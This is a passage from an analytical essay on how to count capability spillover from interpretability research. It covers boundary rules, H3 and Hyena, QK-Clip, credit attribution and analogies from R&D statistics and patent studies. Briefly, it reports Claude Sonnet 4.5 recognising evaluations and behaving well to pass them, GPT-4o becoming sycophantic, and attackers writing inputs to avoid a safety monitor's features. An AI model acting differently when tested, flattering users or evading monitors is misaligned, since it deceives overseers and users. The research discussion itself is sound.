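| Tested: interventions support the mechanism | Restricted and excluded loss | Growth of the query weights in *One QK Channel, Many Sources* |

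Most stability diagnostics in ordinary training logs belong in the top two rows of the right-hand column. The studies behind them can sit much lower in the table, which makes these cases the hardest to place on the scale. Wortsman and colleagues tested the mechanism by which very large logits cause harm, but the explanation for why logits grow under Muon is still a hypothesis. The interpretation of the K2 curve relies on both, so its place in the table depends on which one a person has in mind. The curve also moved down the table because somebody did the experiment, although engineers still compute it the same way.

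A method can also belong in more than one row. Researchers would call both the impoliteness and sycophancy directions persona vectors, but the association was strong for impoliteness and weak for sycophancy. Turn-averaged features are associations when a language model labels them, but the links between them have passed an intervention test.

The scale can't determine whether the right-hand column counts as interpretability, because that depends on the definition. The experiments on query weights count if interpretability requires only a tested mechanism, but not if it requires an account of what the model has learned, however good the evidence is.

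The columns also overlap somewhat. Weight decay is part of the training procedure, but in the grokking experiments it also helps explain why the network ended up with trigonometry instead of a memorised table. Similarly, rounding errors made the leading directions of the query weights grow, but the model may have learned some of these directions from text beforehand, and they may have been useful. If a researcher showed that one of them helped an attention head find names, that direction would help explain both how the model works and why it collapsed.

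## How capability spillover is tallied and how the boundary changes the result

There is no standard tally of capability spillover. An analyst who wants a total has to decide which research counts as interpretability, what unit to measure gains in, how much of each gain to credit to the research, and which safety gains to weigh against the total. People who disagree about how far interpretability has advanced AI have often made these choices differently without saying so.

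### What goes into the total

*The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, which Elliot Mckernon wrote for the research group Convergence Analysis in July 2023, uses one of the widest boundary rules in the debate. Its example of an interpretability insight that led directly to better models is Chinchilla, a DeepMind study of how to divide a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more training text. DeepMind used the result to train a model that outperformed its competitors, and other developers could use the result too. But the researchers got it by comparing the losses of many training runs, without looking inside the models, so even the broad technical definition of interpretability excludes it.

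Here is how the list of gains grows as the rule gets wider:

| Boundary rule | Research in the category | Capability gains to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering only | Work on induction heads | Model designs that this work inspired |
| Any research on a model's internals | Also studies of attention logits and activation norms | Also QK normalisation and QK-Clip |
| Any insight into how to build or understand language models | Also scaling studies | Also Chinchilla and the models that followed its advice |

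In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan expect the effects of research to be heavy-tailed, meaning that most findings change little and a few change a great deal. If so, one or two findings make up most of any total.

### Three routes and few known gains

Hobbhahn and Chan identified three routes from interpretability to capability: direct insight, motivation for new ideas, and support for capability work. In 2023, they had much more evidence for some of these routes than for others.

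They knew of no case of direct insight. The closest example was SoLU, a change to the MLP layers that made neurons easier to interpret with almost no loss in performance. Stephen Casper, whose comments they published, pointed out that most methods for making networks more interpretable make them somewhat worse at their task.

The two capability papers that interpretability had motivated both drew on Anthropic's work on induction heads, as their authors confirmed.

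Support for capability work was still a prediction about future tools. For example, a developer who could tell whether a network had learned a particular concept might need fewer rounds of trial and error to fine-tune it (train it further for a specific purpose). If training monitors count as interpretability, the Kimi Team's use of the max logit is a good real example of such support. Including monitors would therefore increase the total and add a kind of spillover that had hardly any cases before.

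Hobbhahn and Chan concluded that work on interpreting specific networks had led to very few capability gains beyond the two papers. They wrote that most progress had come from high-level insights and trial and error rather than a detailed understanding of networks.

They did not find this very reassuring because, like Nanda, they thought the tools might not be good enough yet. They also thought the potential capability gains from interpretability were probably proportional to its usefulness for alignment. If so, better tools will increase both but leave the ratio between them about the same.

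Commenters on the post gave a few numbers but no calculations to support them. One thought that norms about what to publish could change the speed of capability progress by about 10 per cent. Another doubted that even an influential independent writer on AI accounted for 0.1 per cent of the variation in capabilities. The two commenters were estimating different quantities, which is fairly common in this debate.

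### H3 and Hyena

The best-documented case of inspiration is H3, which *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) presented as an alternative to attention. The computation required for attention grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length quadruples the computation. H3 is a state space model, which carries a running memory forward through the text, and its computation grows only slightly faster than the length. At the time, state space models were worse than transformers at predicting language.

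To find out why, the researchers used two artificial tasks:

- In the induction head task, a special token appears early in a sequence and again at the end, and the model has to name the token that followed it the first time.
- In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and has to answer "2".

According to Fu and colleagues, Olsson and colleagues argued that the ability to solve tasks like these accounts for most of a transformer's in-context learning. Two existing state space models, S4D and Gated State Spaces, did badly on the tasks. Fu and colleagues inferred that these models could not reliably remember a token after a particular event or compare tokens across a sequence, and they designed H3 to do both.

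| Design | Induction head task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Attention | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The perplexity scores come from models with about 125 million parameters, and the task scores come from smaller, two-layer models.

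H3 closed most of the gap to the transformer. A hybrid with two attention layers reached a perplexity of 19.6, one point below the transformer. Most of that point should not be counted as spillover from interpretability, because Gated State Spaces, with two attention layers added in the same way, scored 19.8. The design that came out of the induction-head tasks therefore improved perplexity by 3.0 points without attention layers but by only 0.2 with them, presumably because attention layers can already do the recall that the older design lacked.

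Interpretability was also only one of several influences on H3. Its designers took the multiplication steps from linear attention, a variant of attention that needs less compute, and credit associative recall to a paper other than Olsson and colleagues'. They also did hardware engineering, writing FlashConv, an algorithm that makes state space models run faster on GPUs. Olsson and colleagues mainly contributed a good reason to test for recall.

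Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) extended the approach in *Hyena Hierarchy*. They describe their test tasks as grounded in mechanistic interpretability, and they made the tasks harder, for example by enlarging the vocabulary, to see how quickly each design got worse. From the results they identified three properties that they thought a replacement for attention should have, one of which was that the layer should process a text differently depending on its content. At 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity with 20 per cent less training compute. On texts of 64,000 tokens, its layers ran 100 times as fast as an optimized version of attention.

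Poli and colleagues also draw the boundary of interpretability loosely. The interpretability papers they cite include the one by Power and colleagues that first described grokking, which reported a surprising pattern in training but did not reverse engineer the networks.

Concern about H3 among people working on AI safety helped prompt Hobbhahn and Chan's post. Some commentators doubted that it mattered much. One wrote in 2023 that researchers had credited interpretability for capability advances before, but that as far as he knew none had contributed to the best models or lasted as models grew. He cited the "bitter lesson", the observation that structure people build into AI systems by hand usually loses to more computing power, though he allowed for exceptions, including attention and normalisation layers. He also warned that one advance that did last could have a very large effect, so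 a short record of failures is weak evidence.

His scepticism now looks less justified. Tri Dao, one of H3's designers, later co-wrote Mamba, a state space model that builds on the H3 layer, and companies including NVIDIA and AI21 have released language models that combine Mamba layers with attention. It is unclear how much of this traces back to induction heads, since each step added new ideas. An analyst who stopped counting in 2023 would have recorded H3 as a small gain, but including the later models could justify recording a larger one.

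### A claim of almost no spillover

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, took a stronger position in a 2023 online discussion. He said that research on transparency, his term for work on understanding models, had produced almost no capability externalities. He challenged others to name one substantial advance in the state of the art that this research had decisively influenced. Someone suggested Hyena, provided it performed as well as its paper claimed.

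Hendrycks counts an advance only if it is both large and decisively due to transparency research. Hyena arguably meets neither condition. Stability fixes such as QK normalisation and QK-Clip are stronger candidates, because engineers turned to both in response to growing attention logits. They are serious counterexamples to Hendrycks's claim if watching attention logits counts as transparency research; otherwise, his claim is much easier to defend. People who agree on every fact about K2 can therefore still disagree about whether he was right.

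He also proposed settling such questions by measurement. A researcher applies a method to a model and records a general capability score, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks, and a safety score, such as how well people can detect a hidden fault planted in it. If only the safety score improves, there is no externality. This works for a technique that a researcher can switch on and off. It would not have detected H3, because the gain from the work on induction heads appeared in a different model that other people built, while the performance of the models Olsson and colleagues studied did not change.

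Assessments from 2025 and 2026 have mostly moved on to other questions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* lists both what interpretability is and how to reduce the downside risks of the research as open problems. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, describes interpretability techniques as inherently dual-use. The danger it discusses is misuse, for example by an attacker who learns which features a safety monitor watches and writes inputs that avoid them. It recommends care in publishing such details but rejects restrictions on the research itself.

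There are signs that the field has become more useful, which by Hobbhahn and Chan's reasoning should also mean more spillover. Potts (2025) wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that success stories were increasing fast. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that his team now grounds its work in tasks that researchers can test on current models. Such tasks should make the safety gains easier to measure, but there still seems to be no public estimate of the capability gains.

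### Units and shares

The H3 paper reports perplexity, the Hyena paper reports training compute, and the Kimi Team reports a loss curve without spikes. An analyst has to convert these results into one unit before adding them up.

Training compute is probably the most practical measure of spillover. A 20 per cent saving on DeepSeek's V3 run would be worth about $1.1 million at the rental price DeepSeek used, although Poli and colleagues showed this saving only on much smaller models. Valuing a stability fix requires an estimate of what would have gone wrong without it. If a fix lowered the chance of losing the whole V3 run from 20 to 5 per cent, the expected saving would be 15 per cent of $5.576 million, or about $840,000. Both probabilities are invented. The real saving could easily be smaller, because teams can usually restart from a checkpoint, but it could also be larger if the fix allowed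 them to use a better optimizer.

The attributable share is harder to estimate because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. *Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”* makes this point about interpretability techniques in general. To judge one, a researcher has to ask how much effort others will put into using it for capabilities and how the results will compare with a world without the technique.

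If no one had monitored the max logit, training runs would still have succeeded, because DeepSeek's method and Anson and Aitchison's both control the logits without a monitor. If the best alternative would have given the Kimi Team 70 per cent of the benefit, only the remaining 30 per cent depended on QK-Clip. If another team would have invented QK-Clip six months later, the gain is being able to use it six months earlier.

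Shares of the credit can also add up to more than 100 per cent. QK-Clip needs both a measurement of the max logit and code that shrinks the weights. The benefit disappears if either is missing, so each gets 100 per cent of the credit under a simple counterfactual test. The Shapley value, a standard method from game theory, avoids this double counting by averaging what each contributor adds over every order in which they could be added. Two contributors that are both necessary get half each.

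### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that mechanistic research has produced a capability gain of 2 and a safety gain of 10, in some common unit. Its ratio of capability to safety gains is 2/10 = 0.2. A stability fix has produced a capability gain of 10, and the diagnostic behind it accounts for 80 per cent of that, or 8. The total capability gain is then

C = C₀ + αβG

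where

- C₀ is the gain from mechanistic research itself, here 2
- G is the whole gain from the stability fix, here 10
- β is the share of G that the diagnostic accounts for, here 0.8
- α is the share of the diagnostic's contribution that goes back to interpretability research

If the safety gain stays at 10, the results are:

| Treatment of the diagnostic | α | Capability gain C | Ratio to safety gain |
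|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 0 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Count only what it owes to interpretability | 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.28 |
| Count it as interpretability | 1 | 10 | 1.00 |

The ratio rises from 0.2 to 1.0 even though mechanistic researchers did the same work and got the same results. An analyst who reported only the 1.0 could leave readers thinking that reverse engineering helps capabilities as much as safety.

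A boundary rule sets α by definition, at 1 if monitoring counts as interpretability and at 0 if it does not. The middle row instead bases α on how much the people who built the diagnostic relied on interpretability research. The 0.1 is only an illustration, and there is little evidence about the real value.

The importance of β depends on α. Using β = 0.5 would lower the ratio under full inclusion from 1.0 to 0.7 if the analyst split the credit for the fix equally, but only from 0.28 to 0.25 if α were 0.1. An analyst who is confident that α is small can therefore use a rough estimate of β. In this example, α has to reach 0.25 before the diagnostic doubles the original ratio.

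### Adding the diagnostic's safety gain

The example so far is unfair to the diagnostic, because it adds the capability gain and ignores any safety gain. If S₀ is the safety gain from mechanistic research and T is the diagnostic's own safety gain, a consistent ratio is

R = (C₀ + αβG) / (S₀ + αT)

The same α appears above and below the line, on the assumption that interpretability deserves the same share of credit for both gains. With S₀ = 10 and the other numbers as before, R is:

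| Diagnostic's safety gain T | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

When T is 40, the boundary makes no difference, because the diagnostic's ratio is 8/40 = 0.2, the same as that of mechanistic research, and combining them leaves the ratio unchanged. Including the diagnostic makes interpretability look worse if T is below 40 and better if T is above 40.

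T is probably small compared with the capability gain, because a monitor that keeps a training run stable does not make the finished model more honest or easier to control. But an analyst should estimate T before leaving it out. Calculating these ratios does not determine which one a funder should act on.

### Routine measurement and research

Government statisticians have had a similar boundary problem for decades in deciding which of a company's activities count as research and development (R&D). Under their standard guide, the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, an activity counts as R&D only if it is novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible.

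The OECD counts investigating new methods of measuring temperature as R&D, but not keeping daily temperature records. Routine tests do not count even when research staff carry them out, and data collection counts only when it is an integral part of a research project. By this standard, a team that logs the max logit during an ordinary run is not doing research. Wortsman and colleagues were doing research when they measured the same quantity to test a hypothesis, and so were Huang and colleagues when they designed new monitors.

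The OECD similarly excludes troubleshooting from R&D under normal circumstances, but if a problem in production calls for new research, that research counts as "feedback" R&D. Restarting a run from a checkpoint would not qualify, but QK-Clip probably would, since the known remedies had failed and the team had to develop a new one.

Large training runs complicate this because a run can be both an experiment and a way to make a product. Under the OECD's rule for such cases, if a company builds the first of a new line of icebreakers partly to test the design and partly to break ice, only the additional cost due to the ship's experimental nature counts as R&D. This resembles an attributable share, although the OECD applies it to spending, not results.

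The manual also has criteria for deciding whether two projects belong to the same field. Statisticians compare the knowledge the projects draw on, the phenomena or problems they address, their methods and staff, and the areas where people apply the results. Research on exploding logits and research on induction heads address different problems, but their methods overlap in part because both involve measuring attention. The OECD asks only for content that is "the same or sufficiently similar", so careful statisticians could disagree about this case.

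An analyst who follows the manual would not count routine logging as research. The analyst would still have to classify the studies that the monitors are based on, either as interpretability or in a category of their own.

### Finer patent classes

Economists who study knowledge spillovers have seen a change of classification alter a well-known result. In 1993, Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson asked whether inventors learn more from others nearby. They compared two groups of patents:

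1. They took a set of original patents and found the later patents that cited them.
2. For each citing patent, they found a control patent from about the same date and in the same technology class that did not cite the original.
3. They compared how often the citing patents and the control patents came from the same place as the original.

The control patents account for the clustering of industries. Many citations of Californian computer-chip patents come from California simply because many chip companies are there. If, hypothetically, 30 per cent of citing patents and 20 per cent of control patents come from the same state as the original patent, the 10-point difference is the estimated effect of distance on learning.

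The economists found large effects of this kind. Thompson and Fox-Kean (2005), in *Patent citations and the geography of knowledge spillovers*, objected that the technology classes were too broad. A control patent could come from the same class as the citing patent but from a different industry based elsewhere, which would make the 20 per cent too low. They repeated the comparison with much finer subclasses. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, the effects for states and metropolitan areas disappeared, while the effect for countries remained.

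The original team replied in the same journal. In *Localized knowledge spillovers and patent citations*, Murata, Nakajima and colleagues (2011) later measured distances directly instead of using state and city boundaries, and found solid evidence of local spillovers even with finer controls.

Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2019) repeated the exercise in *Knowledge spillovers and patent citations* with 44,016 original patents from 1976, compared with Thompson and Fox-Kean's 2,724. They matched controls at four levels of detail. For the 1976 patents, the effects within the United States again disappeared at the finest level. For patents from 1986, 1996 and 2006, the effects were significant at every level and had grown over time.

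The method Kwon and colleagues used can be applied to interpretability, although their patent classes determined which patents served as controls, whereas a boundary rule determines which gains go into the total. They ran the same calculation under several classifications and reported which results held up. For patents from 1986 onwards, the choice of class affected the size of the effect but not its existence. In the invented example, capability gains are either a fifth of the safety gains or equal to them, depending on the boundary. Kwon and colleagues also had hundreds of thousands of citations, while an analyst of interpretability has a handful of cases and must guess most of the numbers.

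## The argument that counting diagnostics inflates the cost of mechanistic research

The case for leaving stability diagnostics out of the tally is that mechanistic research should not have to answer for capability gains it did not cause. The argument has three premises:

1. The purpose of the tally is to guide decisions about doing, publishing or funding more reverse engineering.
2. Stability diagnostics neither use knowledge of features and circuits nor produce any.
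3. The capability gains from stability diagnostics are large compared with the documented gains from circuit research.

If all three are true, a tally that includes the diagnostics makes reverse engineering look much riskier than it is, and people who rely on it will do too little reverse engineering.

This version of the argument is a reconstruction. The closest published remarks are Stephen Casper's comments in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* Casper thought that types of interpretability research, even within mechanistic research, probably differ greatly in their implications for safety and for risky capabilities. If so, a single total for all of them is a poor guide to any particular type. He also doubted that mechanistic interpretability is the right category, which suggests judging projects by their likely effects, regardless of field.

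Hobbhahn and Chan draw similar distinctions in the same post. They think foundational insights carry the most risk because these can change how people design and train models. In their view, detection methods such as probes carry less risk, and a paper that reports one more circuit carries very little. Even a tally limited to reverse engineering would therefore combine work with very different risks.

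### Who needs the tally

One objection to the first premise is that funders and employers often support a whole field. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for interpretability in general. Some of his reasons concern safety, such as blocking attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and others are commercial. For example, lenders can't use models that nobody can explain for mortgage decisions that the law requires them to explain. An employer with both motives would want to know what the whole field produces.

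Teams also change what they work on. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which Neel Nanda leads, says in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it doesn't much care whether it keeps its name. A company's budget for mechanistic interpretability may therefore pay for a lot of other work.

This objection shows that different decisions need different tallies, but not that stability diagnostics belong in any of them. Moonshot AI paid for K2's max-logit monitor because it wanted to train K2, and it would have needed the monitor even if no interpretability team existed. A company that employs both interpretability researchers and training engineers could add up the gains from both groups, but closing the interpretability team would not remove the monitor. A funder deciding whether to pay for more circuit research needs to know what the extra research would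 cause.

Some researchers still treat reverse engineering as a separate programme. Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends it in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a reply to Nanda's team. Gao compares it to using a proper debugger instead of scattering print statements through a program. He also thinks researchers can measure progress, for example by deleting everything outside a proposed circuit and checking whether the model still performs the task. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests he knows of, so there is much room for improvement.

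Gao points to progress on weaker tests. A well-known circuit from 2022 contained more than two dozen whole attention heads, with 64 channels each. His team can now explain behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though in models it trained to be simple inside. A max-logit monitor would not raise a score on any of these tests. A tally for reverse engineering alone is therefore useful to whoever decides how much to spend on this programme.

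The programme's boundaries are not very clear, though. One commenter told Gao that nobody could hold a full explanation of a large model in their head. The commenter also could not see why the programme should have a different name from pragmatic interpretability if its goal is only to give more reliable answers than simpler methods do.

### Whether the diagnostics depend on circuit research

The second premise holds for the best-known case, because the Kimi Team chose its threshold and wrote its fix without knowing what any head did. The best objection is that some recent diagnostics, such as the monitors for the effects of accumulating rounding errors, are based on mechanisms. The premise would therefore be false if "mechanisms" replaced "features and circuits".

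The narrower wording is reasonable for a tally about reverse engineering, since more or fewer studies of induction heads would probably not have changed whether researchers learned how rounding errors build up. But an analyst who wants to tally all research on mechanisms inside networks cannot use this premise to exclude those monitors.

Potts makes a broader objection. He counts free-form studies of outlier values and attention sinks as interpretability work, even when they rely on intuition and trial and error, and says they have led to many fundamental improvements. Knowing about sinks also helps an engineer interpret a high max logit, as the false alarms in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed. Diagnostics therefore sometimes use knowledge of what heads do, though most of their value probably doesn't depend on it. If so, an analyst should attribute a small share of the gains to interpretability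 instead of none.

Another of Casper's 2023 pieces, *EIS II*, could be used against the whole idea of a boundary. It tells a parable about an image classifier with a serious labelling fault. Alice, a skilled mechanistic researcher, works very hard to identify the neurons involved, but a fix based on her account causes a new fault. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices that some groups of people are missing from the training data, has the model retrained on better data, and mostly solves the problem.

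Casper concludes that interpretability tools are "entirely fungible" with other tools for describing, evaluating and debugging models. He would treat a circuit, a test score and an observation about the training data equally, as long as each helps an engineer. He also warns against judging different kinds of solution by different standards. On this view, an activation norm counts as a tool in the same way a circuit does.

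Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied under Casper's *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* (2023) that its broad definition of interpretability left him unsure what was *not* interpretability. A tally based on that definition would include most of the work of testing and improving models, so it would be hard to learn anything about interpretability from the total.

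Casper's point about usefulness also doesn't settle what caused a gain. Alice's and Bob's methods are interchangeable only in that either might have fixed the classifier. If Bob's retrained model is also more accurate, nobody should attribute that improvement to Alice's research, because two tools can do the same job without either having contributed to the other.

### How large the gains are

The published record supports the third premise, but the evidence is limited for both circuit research and diagnostics. Circuit research is documented to have influenced a few model designs, mainly H3 and those that followed it. K2 is a more impressive example for diagnostics, but it is unclear how much of its success depended on the fix.

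Casper expected engineering-relevant interpretability to consist mostly of "fairly simple debugging work", and he noted that a useful tool need not lead to risky advances. That is probably true of most debugging tools, but K2's monitor, which is also simple, helped a company train a trillion-parameter model. A simple method can have a large effect if it removes an obstacle to a very large training run.

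The main objection is that people may not have recorded the gains from circuit research. Potts thinks one could make a very long list of improvements due to interpretability. His examples include a 2013 method for explaining image classifiers, which its inventors used to find a better classifier, and a discovery that led researchers to improve vision transformers by adding extra tokens called registers. He also credits induction heads with helping to produce two language-model designs, H3 and BASED. Most of his other examples came from interpretability in a broader sense, so they would raise the total for the whole field but add little to the total for circuit research.

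Some gains would be hard to record. A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* pointed out that Chris Olah's articles are common reading in machine-learning courses and may make people better engineers. Another commenter doubted that any of Olah's interpretability articles would make a top-ten list of good engineers' recommendations. The first commenter would bet that one would make the list only at odds of two to one in their favour, so neither seemed very confident of a large effect.

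The company Goodfire provides a more direct challenge to the third premise, because it wants to use features to control training. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes training a model on text that does basic math in the voice of a pirate. The model gets better at math and also learns to talk like a pirate. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire breaks the gradient into contributions from the features of a sparse autoencoder:

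contribution of feature k = the average over all tokens of f_k × (d_k · g)

Here f_k is how strongly the feature is present at a token, d_k is the feature's direction, and g is the gradient in the residual stream at that token.

A training team that logs the gradient norm starts from similar information but keeps only the gradient's size. Suppose the gradient is (3, 4) for one text and (4, 3) for another, where the first entry corresponds to math and the second to pirate speech. The norm is 5 for both texts. If both features are present at strength 1, Goodfire's method gives contributions of 3 and 4 for the first text and 4 and 3 for the second, so a researcher can see that the second text teaches more math.

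Simply deleting the pirate direction from the gradient fails, because the model learns the same thing another way. Goodfire says other algorithms avoid this. It also trained a model to hallucinate less by using a probe on a frozen copy of the model as a source of rewards, and reports that the method still worked after billions of tokens of training. A model that makes up fewer facts is both safer and more useful, so this result probably belongs on both sides of a tally.

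Goodfire expects its approach to get much more out of each unit of compute, but its essay includes no measurements of this. If the company is right, capability gains from knowledge of features could grow quickly, and the third premise would become less true every year. Attributing the gains from diagnostics to circuit research would still be a mistake, but a less important one. In the invented units used earlier, adding a diagnostic's gain of 8 to a mechanistic gain of 2 multiplies the total by five, while adding it to a mechanistic gain of 40 raises the total by only a fifth.

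### Pragmatic interpretability and the consistency test

An analyst should use the same rule to decide which safety benefits and which capability gains to attribute to interpretability. This is a problem for some versions of the inflation argument, because several of the best-known safety benefits come from simple methods that involve no reverse engineering.

Nanda's team gives the example of Anthropic's alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behavior unexpectedly fell to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic computed the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, one of which suggested a test, and subtracted this "steering vector" from the activations during the evaluation. The rate of misaligned behavior then rose to about 8 per cent.

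In a talk about the new strategy, Nanda said that ambitious reverse engineering had been no use on the project. Sparse autoencoders, which had taken the field years of effort, did no better than the difference between two prompts. His team writes that the project, "despite not being mech interp", was best suited to mechanistic interpretability researchers because they have experience working with a model's internals.

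Pragmatic interpretability, as the team describes it, means choosing a problem that matters for the safety of very capable AI, finding a task on today's models that tracks progress on it, and trying the simplest methods first. The team sorts methods by whether they use a model's internals and whether their purpose is understanding:

| | To understand or explain behavior | For other purposes |
|---|---|---|
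| Uses weights or activations | Mechanistic interpretability | "Model internals", such as steering and probes that detect misuse |
| Does not use them | Black-box interpretability, such as reading the reasoning a model writes out | Standard machine learning |

The team used to work only on mechanistic interpretability but now covers everything in the table except standard machine learning. It calls this scope "mechanistic OR interpretability".

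A max-logit monitor uses activations to keep a training run stable, so it falls under "model internals", along with the steering of Sonnet 4.5. The team doesn't discuss training monitors and would be unlikely to choose one as a project, since it selects problems for their relevance to safety. But anyone who uses the team's table as a boundary rule, without its other criteria, has to count K2's monitor.

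An analyst can still treat the two cases differently by adopting another rule and applying it throughout:

| Boundary rule | Steering Sonnet 4.5 | K2's max-logit monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Uses internals to explain a model | Excluded | Excluded |
| Uses internals connected to something identifiable, such as awareness of a test | Included | Excluded |
| Uses internals for a safety purpose | Included | Excluded |
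| Uses internals for any purpose | Included | Included |

Requiring an explanation removes K2's monitor from the capability side of the tally, but it also removes the Sonnet 4.5 steering result from the safety side, which weakens the case for mechanistic research. In August 2025, shortly before that result, Potts wrote that he still could not point to a case in which interpretability had made AI safer. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed it from the model's behavior, and as far as the public knows, no circuit analysis helped explain or fix it. If simple methods accounted for 6 of the 10 units of safety gain in the invented example, excluding them would raise the mechanistic ratio from 0.2 to 0.5.

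The rule about identifiable content counts the steering result as interpretability and excludes the monitor, regardless of whether the gains are welcome. It also attributes to interpretability any capability gains from steering, probes and sparse autoencoders, including any that Goodfire achieves. This seems the fairest rule for an analyst who wants to credit interpretability with pragmatic safety work.

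Considering a project's purpose is also reasonable. The Kimi Team wanted a more capable model and got one, so the gain was intended rather than spillover. But purpose is easy to misdescribe, and many projects have more than one. A company could call a study safety research when reporting its benefits and product research when asked about its capability spillover.

Writers who list only the benefits of pragmatic methods do not fail the test, because they are not tallying anything. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, for example, says that these methods could quickly produce probes and steering vectors that measurably affect problems such as hidden goals. An analyst would be inconsistent if they took benefits from such a list but counted only circuit papers when estimating capability spillover.

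Some sceptics pass the test easily because they expect little from interpretability of either kind. In a reply to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a commenter who appears to be Dan Hendrycks says he left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems because he doubted the mechanistic approach. Hendrycks had also argued that transparency research caused almost no capability spillover. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* similarly argued that anyone who thinks mechanistic interpretability is too weak to help with safety should expect it to add little to capabilities. Another commenter disagreed, saying there were already more and better papers using interpretability for capabilities than for alignment.

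*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticizes the pragmatic approach for keeping the tools of interpretability while judging them by a chosen downstream metric. Engineers judge a stability diagnostic in much the same way, by whether the run finishes with a good loss. If success on a metric were enough to make work count as interpretability, there would be no principled way to include the steering vector and exclude K2's monitor.

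New methods may make the boundary harder to draw. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), which responds to both Nanda's team and Gao, proposes training an AI assistant to predict a model's behavior from its activations. The assistant must pass its information through a small set of concepts that people can inspect. This meets the rule about identifiable content, but it is unclear whether it would count as reverse engineering, because the assistant might encode detailed information about the model while its users understood only a few concepts.

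### Defining the spillover away

The inflation argument can also lead to undercounting spillover. Suppose an analyst defines interpretability as analysis only and calls anything that improves a model engineering. The study of induction heads then counts as interpretability, but the gains from H3 count as engineering. Interpretability could never have capability spillover under this definition, because the analyst would relabel every gain as engineering.

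This relabelling error confuses the research that causes a gain with the place where the gain appears. Spillover nearly always appears in somebody else's project, so an analyst who looks only at the original study will miss nearly all of it. Potts makes a related point about sceptics who say interpretability is merely analysis. He argues that by excluding the improvement step, they have "simply defined the field too narrowly", because the best techniques are often ones that can directly improve a model.

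The same relabelling can hide safety benefits. If the steering of Sonnet 4.5 is "just engineering" because it was an application, then using a well-understood circuit to fix a dangerous behavior would be engineering too. Interpretability would then have no costs or benefits to tally.

An analyst can avoid the error by classifying research before finding out whether it improved anything. For example, two studies might use the same methods to examine attention sinks, but only the second leads to a better model. If the first counts as interpretability, the second must too, and the analyst should then estimate how much of the improvement it caused.

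The inflation argument passes this check if it excludes stability diagnostics on the grounds that they don't depend on knowledge of features or circuits. The same grounds would exclude a max-logit monitor that never helped anyone. The argument would fail if it excluded K2's monitor on the grounds that the monitor turned out to be valuable.

The argument's supporters also have to attribute capability gains to circuit research when a diagnostic does depend on it. Suppose a team tracked the induction scores of its attention heads, saw that induction heads were not forming, and corrected the problem in time to save the training run. Circuit research would then be responsible for part of that gain, even though the team used the scores for engineering.

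## The argument that diagnostics and interpretability share one toolkit

The main argument for counting stability diagnostics as interpretability is that engineers and interpretability researchers both measure activations inside networks, often with the same code. If they share a toolkit, a tally that covers only circuit research will understate how much capability has come from looking inside networks. Like the inflation argument, this one is reconstructed from more general views.

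"Sharing a toolkit" could mean any of three things:

- Both groups use the same instruments.
- Both groups study the same objects inside networks.
- Findings pass from one group to the other.

An analyst needs the third claim to attribute an engineer's capability gain to interpretability research, because the first two could be true of groups that had never heard of each other.

### The same instruments

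PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, lets a programmer attach a small function called a forward hook to any part of a model. Whenever that part finishes a computation, PyTorch passes the result to the function, which can record it, summarise it or change it. A few lines of code determine what the hook is for:

- An engineer's hook might compute the RMS norm of a layer's output and write it to a log.
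- A researcher who wants to train a sparse autoencoder would save the whole vector.
- For activation patching, the hook would replace the vector with one from another input.

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, used hooks to read six kinds of activation, including the residual stream and the outputs of attention and MLP layers. They kept only summary numbers, such as the mean, the RMS and the maximum. They could have used the same hooks to save the full activation vectors and look for features in them.

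Diagnostics and interpretability overlap less for the statistic that mattered most in K2, each attention head's max logit. The pseudocode in *Kimi K2* treats this value as already computed during attention. An ordinary hook cannot read it from a fused kernel, so standard interpretability tools are little help in getting it.

Both groups also run experiments that change something inside the model. In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) multiplied all the attention logits of an image model by ten partway through training. When they did this at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still rising, attention entropy in the first layer dropped sharply and training became unstable. At epoch 50, entropy dropped less and the model recovered, but it ended up less accurate than an unmodified model.

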